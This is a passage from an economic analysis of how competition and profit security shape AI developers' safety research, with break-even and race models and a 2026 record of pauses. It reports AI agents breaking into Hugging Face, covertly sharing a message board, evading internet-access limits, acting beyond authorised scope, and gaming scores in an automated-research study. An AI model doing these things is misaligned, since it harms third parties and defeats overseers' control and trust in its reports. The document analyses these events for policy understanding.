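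| OpenAI | No. First most often, but overtaken repeatedly | Not shown. Still seeking outside money | A foundation, whose wealth is mostly OpenAI shares | Company statements and unnamed sources |
| Alphabet | No. Longest lead 23 days | Yes for the whole company, unknown for Gemini | Advertising profits, if the founders choose | Audited |
| Meta | Never led | Yes for the whole company, unknown for its models | Advertising profits, though Meta sought new capital | Audited, with press reports on the new capital |
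| xAI | Never led | Not shown | SpaceX's other businesses and chip rental, if Musk chooses | Press reports and Anthropic's prospectus |
| DeepSeek | Never led | Unknown | High-Flyer's trading profits, if Liang chooses | No published accounts |

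## How insecure profits change the value of a slow project

A developer that may lose its profits has less reason to start slow research, because it may fall behind or run out of money before the results arrive. A small model can illustrate how large this effect could be, using round numbers rather than figures from any developer's accounts.

### A break-even model

Suppose a project costs a firm c a year for T years, then earns it b a year, through extra sales or avoided losses, for as long as the firm keeps its profitable position. The firm loses that position at a hazard rate h, where a hazard of 10 per cent means roughly a one-in-ten chance of losing it in any year. The firm discounts future money at a rate r. If it loses its position, it stops paying for the project and gets nothing more from it.

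A dollar due in t years is worth e^(−rt) today, and the chance that the firm will still be in position to pay or receive it is e^(−ht). Adding up all the years gives:

expected cost = c × (1 − e^(−(r+h)T))/(r + h)

expected benefit = b × e^(−(r+h)T)/(r + h)

The project breaks even when the two are equal:

b/c = e^((r+h)T) − 1

Raising the hazard by one percentage point therefore has exactly the same effect as raising the discount rate by one percentage point. The table shows the break-even ratio at a discount rate of 10 per cent.

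| Years until results | No hazard | h = 2% | h = 10% | h = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 19 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 6.4 | 402 |

A five-year project that costs $10 million a year would have to earn about $8 million a year afterwards if the hazard were 2 per cent, and $17 million if it were 10 per cent. At 50 per cent it would have to earn $191 million, because the firm has only an 8 per cent chance of keeping its position for five years. If the same project took six months, $3.5 million a year would be enough even at a hazard of 50 per cent.

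The model overstates the value of slow projects because it assumes that they succeed. If only one in five did, the firm would need five times the benefit, and the ratio at a hazard of 10 per cent would rise from 1.7 to 8.6. The model also assumes that a firm in trouble can stop paying. If the firm had to finish the project regardless, the ratio would rise from 1.7 to 2.1 at a hazard of 10 per cent, and from 19 to 47 at 50 per cent.

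### Which hazard to use

Developers sign computing contracts that run for a decade, so they evidently don't expect to lose everything when a rival's model passes theirs. The typical model since GPT-4 has kept first place on Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks. If the hazard is constant, a median of seven weeks means losing first place about 5.1 times a year. If a developer lost everything when it lost first place, the break-even ratio for a five-year project would be about 250 billion. Each dollar of annual cost would have to earn $250 billion a year, so no developer would start anything that took five years.

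A better measure is the chance of dropping out of the leading group. In September 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all within three points of the lead, and a year later Meta was 17 points behind. That was the only departure in the two years to September 2026, or one in about seven company-years, which gives an annual hazard of 14 per cent. At that rate, the break-even ratio for a five-year project is 2.3. Counting Google's weaker position in 2026 as a second departure would double the hazard and raise the ratio to 5.7. With so few departures, the true hazard could be between under 1 per cent and about 80 per cent.

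A developer can fall out of the leading group and still have money, as Meta did from advertising after its models fell behind. A manager can also cancel a project at a firm that is doing well. If the chance of that is 20 per cent a year, the project's hazard is 20 points higher than the firm's. A binding research budget or an endowment would lower the project's hazard without making the market less competitive.

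### Sorting safety work by its payoff

Some safety work makes a model more reliable in ways that customers will pay for now, such as reducing false statements or resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. If the work takes six months, even a developer with a hazard of 50 per cent would fund it if the yearly benefit were about a third of the work's annual cost.

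Secure profits make the most difference to slower methods that also improve the product. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers, for example, can make it more helpful and less harmful. If such a method takes two years to develop and then each year earns back one year's development cost, a developer with a hazard of 10 per cent should fund it and one with a hazard of 50 per cent should not.

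Foundational research, such as working out how a trained network reaches its answers, may take ten years. Suppose it eventually earns half its annual cost each year. Even a developer certain to keep its position would turn the project down on commercial grounds, because it would need the research to earn 1.7 times its annual cost. Secure profits help only if the eventual benefit is fairly large, or if the people in charge want the research for other reasons.

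*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024) sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and considers the companies' incentives to pursue each approach. It names three neglected areas: safety by design, which includes formal proofs that a system will behave in certain ways; the risks that arise when AI systems interact with each other; and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the problem. Little of this work would help to sell a model soon. This count of published papers misses unpublished work, though, and predates the price war by two years.

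### When closer rivals take more risk

The break-even model treats the hazard as fixed, but a developer that slows down to work on safety also makes it easier for rivals to overtake. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this choice for teams racing to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability, x, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ.
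2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1.
3. The team with the highest x − s wins, so cutting safety makes up for a lack of skill.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader can be as careful as it likes until these are equal, which gives:

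s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4. Halving the lead to 0.1 lowers the safety level to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 80 per cent.

More teams usually add risk. When e is 1 and μ is 2, the formulas give a 42 per cent chance of disaster with two teams and 67 per cent with five. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Armstrong and colleagues also found that risk is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. The two teams in this example would then take full precautions.

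Because of public rankings, frontier developers are closer to the model's case in which every developer knows the others' capabilities, and their leads are small. But the model has a single race with a final winner, whereas developers have overtaken each other ten times and stayed in business. It also leaves out profits, so its result is an argument for a wide capability lead, which a developer could have while losing money.

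Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, also considered races without a finish line, in which companies compete to stay ahead. They assumed that coming first brings at least a moderate advantage and that money spent on safety could have bought more speed instead. Each company then gains by cutting safety a little, but its rivals do the same, and they all end up in roughly their original positions with riskier products, which none of them wanted.

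Suppose two companies each earn 10 if both are careful and 4 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it earns 12 and the careful one earns nothing. Each company does better by cutting corners, whatever the other does. Suppose legal liability then reduces the 12 to 8. A company can now expect to earn more by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. Trust therefore encourages care, as does anything that limits a careful company's losses when its rival cuts corners. Cooperation is harder when the leading companies are close, because a small increase in speed can win the lead.

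Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first may not bring much advantage, since late movers can benefit from a leader's research. Fast imitation therefore makes a developer's profits less secure, but it also reduces the reward for racing. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) likewise finds that competition can lead firms to release AI too early, or to wait and learn from their rivals' experiments.

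### Whether richer firms race less

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) offers some support for the hope that profits make firms more cautious. In its model, two firms choose how fast to advance, and a disaster that would hit both becomes more likely the further their capabilities exceed a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk, the rate of safety progress and the firms' current earnings are all low, while only a slower pace is an equilibrium when all three are high. Earnings matter because a firm that earns more has more to lose in a disaster.

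*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between safety and speed in a race to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In this model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depending on how many firms there are.

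Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make a slow pace harder to sustain, which seems to contradict the finding that ignorance is safest. The findings differ because Armstrong's teams choose once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms respond to each other over time and need to see whether a rival has sped up. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which firms facing a high risk of disaster would stop if their rivals did. When they can't monitor each other well, each keeps going in the hope that the others will stop first.

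Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race among three developers. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 per cent. Raising every developer's safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing would cut it only to 54 per cent, so in this model slowing down reduces the risk far more than devoting more computing to safety research. The comparison is more informative than the percentages, because the 75 per cent and the 18 months come from another group's scenario and Gan set the strength of competition so that the developers would choose the assumed speed.

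Fernández Domingos and Han studied this kind of race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between a safe option that moved them forward one step and an unsafe option that moved them one and a half steps. Each unsafe choice raised a player's chance of a setback at the end, up to a limit of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, players took no fewer risks when the limit was 90 per cent than when it was 60. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

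The researchers then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 players. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and this held across the researchers' tests. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, but the statistical evidence was borderline and depended on whether the analysis included each player's first move. These were individuals playing for modest stakes, so the experiment is only weak evidence about companies.

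### Whether customers reward safety

Competition can also make products safer. If customers can tell which of two similar models is safer, the safer one takes sales from the other. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which reviews the economics of accidents, explains that this effect grows as products become closer substitutes, to the point where firms may spend more on safety than society gains from it. Near-equal models and easy switching could therefore push developers to improve the kinds of safety that customers notice.

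Customers have much less reason to pay for the safety of people who never use the product. They also cannot easily judge the chance of a rare disaster. Firms tend to care less about their reputations as the number of competitors grows. Some safety measures drive customers away. Retool, for example, avoided Anthropic's Fable 5 because of its data-retention rule.

Competition also lowers each firm's return on research with a large upfront cost. Suppose a safety method costs $50 million to develop and is worth 10 cents a year per user. A single seller with a billion users would gain $100 million a year. If five firms shared those users equally, each would gain only $20 million a year for the same $50 million.

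A firm's finances also affect its safety. In a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric that the review describes, a firm whose main risk of failure is poor sales spends too little on preventing accidents, while one whose main risk is a ruinous accident may spend more than a fully solvent firm would. Studies of airlines and workplaces have found less safe products or more injuries at firms with low margins. The evidence on market structure is less clear. An early study found more pollution control in concentrated industries, but later work contradicted it. Financial weakness therefore seems a better warning sign than the number of competitors.

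### What a secure developer would choose

The break-even ratio shows whether a project has positive value, but a developer short of chips and engineers also has to compare that project with others. Suppose a developer with a hazard of only 2 per cent can start just one of two projects. Each costs $10 million a year while it runs and earns $20 million a year afterwards. The safety project takes five years and is worth about $54 million today. A new product takes six months and is worth about $152 million. Secure profits make the safety project affordable, but the developer would still earn more from the product.

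A secure developer may also undervalue preventing a catastrophe, because it can lose no more than it owns. If an accident would do $1 trillion of damage and ruin a company worth $100 billion, its owners would bear at most a tenth of the loss. The review also cites sociological research in which managers frequently resisted safety spending that conflicted with profits. Arrow argued that a firm with comfortable profits gains less from any discovery that would replace those profits.

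Askell and colleagues treat companies as if they cared only about profit, but consider this a pessimistic simplification. Managers and employees may fund safety research because they think it matters. In that case, secure profits give them more freedom to act on their beliefs, and whether the research gets funded depends on who they are.

### Results that rivals can use

A developer that publishes a safety result shares the benefit with its rivals, however large its lead. Suppose a five-year project costs $10 million a year and is then worth $6 million a year to each of four similar developers. Even with no hazard, a developer would need $6.5 million a year to break even on its own, so none would start the project alone. Together they would gain $24 million a year, more than the $17 million they would need to break even at a hazard of 10 per cent. A joint project could also continue if one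 member dropped out.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends this kind of cooperation to prevent a race to the bottom. Insurers could also pay for the research, since they benefit when any of their customers has fewer accidents. American car insurers fund an institute that develops safety technology and publishes crash ratings, though insurers rarely cooperate in this way.

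Sharing safety research can also benefit the developer that funds it. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any developer destroys the future profits of all of them, so each gains when its rivals use better safety methods. But each developer counts only its own gain, so it spends less on safety than would be best for the group.

### Research done by AI systems

If AI systems can do safety research quickly, a developer may not need to keep its position for years to benefit from the results. An August 2026 Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do such research on ten kinds of alignment failure, meaning behaviour that developers do not want from a model, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to each failure. The agents had up to 48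 hours to read earlier research, propose training methods, try them on small open-weight models and share their scores.

The agents reduced all ten failures, and their best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while the human ideas closed 20 per cent. At the study's estimate of $4 an hour for each agent, a full run cost about $960, plus the cost of the chips used for training. The researchers were paid $150 an hour.

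The agents had an advantage in the comparison because they could test about 150 methods and keep the best, whereas the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The check for lost abilities was weak enough to miss a drop of about 11 points, and the models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning a method in the hope of a luckier score, but none of these attempts became a reported result.

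In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. This raised the early version's score on an automated alignment audit to 65 per cent, close to the 72 per cent scored by the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But a good audit score doesn't prove that a model is safe. In September, after reviewing cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not revealed the serious misalignment it later found.

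All ten failures had quick tests, so the study mostly shortens work that was already fairly quick to check. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended research whose quality is hard to judge. Some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each trial would take much longer than the 30 minutes of training used here. They worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. In an earlier experiment, described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents worked on the harder problem of training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. They again outperformed human researchers, but Anthropic had set up the task so that it could be scored.

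Rivals can use the same kind of agents to catch up faster. If automation cuts a five-year project to two and a half years but also doubles a developer's hazard from 50 to 100 per cent a year, the break-even ratio falls only from 19 to 15.

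## What developers did with safety work under pressure

If the break-even model is roughly right, a developer that fears losing its position will drop slow research before it drops work that pays off within months. The closest thing to a test of this is OpenAI's 2023 promise to commit a stated amount of computing power to safety research for four years.

### OpenAI's alignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one and have it do much of the work.

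OpenAI's promise did not cover computing power it acquired later, so the promise was smaller than it sounds. If the company's capacity had tripled every year, the promised amount would have been about 7 per cent of the total after one year and 2 per cent after two.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20 per cent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

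The longest capability lead on record did not protect this research. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for the team's first eight months, and OpenAI was in the lead again when it dissolved the team. But OpenAI had no secure profits, and it needed the same chips to serve ChatGPT's users. The team might also have lost its standing in a calmer market because of a personal conflict. In November 2023 Sutskever had joined the directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, and Altman was back within days.

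Some of the team's research continued after the team ended. Leike joined Anthropic the same month to lead similar work. In December 2023 the OpenAI team had published experiments on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and Anthropic's agents worked on that problem in 2026. Competition for staff helped, because researchers can take a slow project to a rival that wants it if their employer loses interest.

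### Rules that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards they require. The 15 April 2025 version added that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google had led the index for three weeks when this version came out, and OpenAI regained the lead with o3 on 16 April.

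The clause concerns safeguards on products, so it did not reduce long-term research. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for it, because a safeguard at one company does little good if people can get the same dangerous capability elsewhere. Still, OpenAI's managers evidently expected that a rival's carelessness might change their own behaviour. Days earlier, the Financial Times had reported that some testers got only days to examine OpenAI's new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. People the newspaper interviewed blamed competition, while OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient.

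On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo telling staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. According to The Information and The Wall Street Journal, he postponed work on advertising, on shopping and health agents, and on a personalised daily briefing. OpenAI was back in the lead ten days later. The episode shows how quickly managers can move people when a rival gets ahead. But the postponed projects in these reports were all products, and it is not known whether safety researchers lost staff or computing power.

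Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 fits the claim better. In 2023 the company had promised to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. The new policy no longer committed it to pause when it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades itself on them instead.

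*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on the critic's blog Tech Trenches, notes that investors valued Anthropic at around $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it. The post does not claim that the valuation caused the change. If money alone protected safety commitments, this one should have become easier to keep. However, Anthropic's high valuation did not give it secure profits, since it was still losing money and OpenAI was ahead of it on the index.

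That same month, Anthropic kept another commitment. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic is still fighting in court. The refusal put government business at risk, but it did not slow the training of Anthropic's next model, whereas a pause would have.

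### Pauses during the price war

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the second half of 2026. This counts against the view that falling prices and short leads make developers neglect safety, because any such neglect should have been most visible then.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks | Its agents' break-in at Hugging Face |
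| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training | Unauthorised actions by Claude models |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models | Until it had more safeguards | An agent got around limits on internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
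| 30 November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Protecting the weights and improving alignment |

The dates mark announcements or first reports. The August entries are based on Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Press Trust of India and Reuters reported OpenAI's September decisions. The Associated Press instead linked the September pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer.

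In July, during a test of their hacking skills, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. thezvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI discovered only after the attack that its models had shared what amounted to a message board during months of training.

Anthropic also reassigned staff. Fortune (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers began switching to security work in April. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that pre-training researchers moved to safeguards and security, and that product teams stopped developing new features. These changes were meant to be temporary, and each team could return to its old work once it had met certain security criteria.

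Neither company had a comfortable lead. Anthropic was first on the index when OpenAI announced its August pause, and OpenAI was first when it announced its September pause. Both kept competing in the meantime. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol three days after the first announcement, and it released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol the day after news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. By mid-November it had a newer flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, so shelving the earlier model probably set it back at the frontier by weeks rather than a whole generation.

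Anthropic's November decision to delay its next model went further. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued and that Anthropic would extend the delay if the improvements were not good enough by January. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

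Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Epoch AI's figures support this. At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, close to the roughly two points by which new leaders have typically overtaken old ones. Google kept releasing models, with four Gemini 4 models out between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on the partisan site Freedom Bunker.

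### Incidents, law and self-interest

Incidents explain the August and September pauses better than profits do. Both pauses came soon after incidents, and neither company's profits had become more secure. Anthropic paused training in the third quarter, when it made a loss after an operating profit in the second.

The November delay is harder to explain. Amodei said that no incident or credible fear of one had prompted it. It came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and the sale had raised about $80 billion, which would fit the hope that more money makes developers more cautious. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of that length, and The Indian Express found a delay over security in the October filing. If this was the same delay, Anthropic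 decided on it before the money from the sale arrived, though it already had more than $130 billion and expected more.

Protecting a model's weights is also good business. A rival that stole them could run Claude without paying for its training, and Anthropic would lose the revenue above running costs that pays for the next model. Even a company that cared only about profit might delay training to prevent such a theft. It would have less reason to delay for the sake of alignment, unless it feared that a badly behaved model would drive away customers or lead to lawsuits.

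Liability is a real concern for a company of Anthropic's size. The company warned investors that the insurance industry as a whole might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, so shareholders could bear much of the loss. The warnings are weaker evidence of caution, because disclosing risks in a filing also limits a company's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes, as John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia, explains in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* Disclosure does not protect the company from claims over a harmful product.

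Political pressure grew during the autumn. The leading developers signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September, after the first pauses. By the end of November a Democratic majority was about to take over Congress. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* said this might make a law on frontier AI more likely, although Trump could veto it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban AI too powerful for people to control. A developer facing a possible ban has an incentive to show that it can restrain itself.

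In July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field. Their reason, quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was that each company faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, considered its safety work sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving ahead.

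Competition for recruits can also help safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. He says those companies then became much more interested in the practice. Amodei is describing his own company, but his account gives a plausible reason for an unprofitable developer to fund safety research.

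This is weak evidence about how developers treat safety research that takes years. Fixing security flaws and tightening access bring benefits within months, so a developer could have chosen the 2026 pauses whether or not its profits were secure.

### What Anthropic told investors and the public

On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that governments and industry govern the pace together, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. Anthropic would take only the first of these steps on its own. Altman supported the call and committed OpenAI to the same step. He also gave "everything happening with safety" as his reason for delaying OpenAI's share sale, though the company had already indicated that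 it was unlikely to be ready before 2027.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objected that Anthropic was winning the race and making money when it called for everyone to slow down. A leader gains if its rivals agree to stop catching up. But OpenAI had taken first place on the index nine days earlier, and Anthropic ended the quarter with an operating loss, so its position was weaker than Karpf thought.

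Ten days after the essay, Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other. According to Nolan, Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 had been through the company's most rigorous alignment tests so far. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* (2026) reports that Anthropic explained that the call to slow down applied to future models that could fully automate AI research. That explanation is consistent with the release, but it left Anthropic free to keep releasing the models that earn its revenue.

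Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as Yeni Şafak reports, and might affect revenue growth. It described safety work as resource-intensive, with an uncertain return. thezvi concluded from the filing that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. In his reading, the company also expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* also mentions the risk that new models could arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them properly. Companies list many risks that never materialise, so these passages don't prove that safety work has slowed Anthropic relative to its competitors.

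On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would keep investing in alignment and interpretability, and would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. Hindustan Times quotes him as saying, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." He added that the stronger financial position only increased the company's resolve, which is close to the hope that secure profits will fund careful safety work. The delay announced eleven days later is consistent with the promise, but Anthropic has yet to keep it through a long period of falling revenue or while far behind a rival.

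Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable, but it wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for all developers. A company that waited 90 days on its own would give its rivals that time to gain on it, but under a common rule it would not fall behind any rival that obeyed.

Developers also made promises to outside evaluators. Since mid-October, six METR researchers have worked with access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that developers have not granted everything they promised, because they also have secrets to protect. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, not ad hoc decisions.

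### Signs of the slow research itself

No developer regularly publishes how many people work on long-horizon safety research, what it costs or how much computing power it uses. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in August 2024 that, by his estimate, about 30 people there had worked on long-term safety and roughly half had left. At Anthropic, perhaps 300 product engineers and technical staff, about 6 per cent of the workforce, moved in 2026, but most of them moved to work that produces quick results.

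Computing power is even harder to track. OpenAI's 20 per cent is the only well-known promise of a specific share, and OpenAI never published figures showing whether it had kept it. The accounts don't help much either, because Anthropic's computing costs for research include everything from safety experiments to training the next Claude. Anthropic could also describe a large part of its ordinary research as safety work, because it argues that it needs more powerful models to make AI safer, as The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* explains.

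Publications are an incomplete record of companies' safety work. Delaney and Guest counted an average of fewer than three safety papers a month from three companies combined, and their count stops in July 2024. A company could also publish fewer papers because it had become more secretive, without doing less research.

Interpretability, the study of how a trained network reaches its answers, has the longest record. Anthropic's researchers published their earliest papers on it in 2021. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, and the company's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) showed how to separate a very small model's activity into "features" that each correspond to something a person can recognise. A year later the researchers had found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and in 2025 they traced some of the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches an answer.

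Anthropic sustained this research for years without secure profits. Investors paid for the work, and the founders wanted it done. It was probably also cheap compared with training models, and it helped attract staff. This is the clearest exception to the argument that slow safety research needs protected profits, though it doesn't show how much more Anthropic would have done with more money.

OpenAI also continued its interpretability work after its alignment team was disbanded. In November 2025, its researchers published a way to train small models with most of their connections removed, which makes the remaining ones easier to follow.

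### Google DeepMind and its rich parent

If a wealthy owner is enough to sustain safety work, Google DeepMind should have the easiest time, since Alphabet's advertising profits could pay for a large safety programme. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, reported that their team grew by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent in the first part of 2024, while OpenAI's was breaking up. They gave no headcount, so the team could still have been a small part of the company.

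Alphabet's wealth did not stop competition from affecting its decisions, as Schumpeter would have expected of a rich company facing a new technology. In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google's managers declared a "code red". The New York Times reported the next month that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept and to speed up reviews of whether its products were fair. Alphabet had just made a profit of about $60 billion in a year, but much of that came from search, which ChatGPT seemed to threaten.

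In March 2025 Google took first place on the index with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it did not publish its safety report on the model until weeks later. The Financial Times reported in April that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some generative AI papers by six months to protect its competitive position. Neither delay shows that the company cut its safety research.

The company's interpretability team did move to shorter-term work that year. It first reduced its work on sparse autoencoders, the tool that Anthropic had used to find features, because simpler methods did better on some practical tests. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved from trying to understand networks completely to working on problems where it could measure progress sooner. Their reasons were scientific and may well be right.

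The team with the richest parent thus turned towards quicker results, while loss-making Anthropic had paid for years of basic interpretability research. But this compares only two teams, and their choices reflected what particular researchers believed as well as what their employers could afford. The wider record is also limited to about ten well-documented decisions at three companies, and several of those decisions were responses to the same few incidents. None of the three companies had a lasting profit from frontier models, so the record has no example of the kind of company the safety argument relies on.
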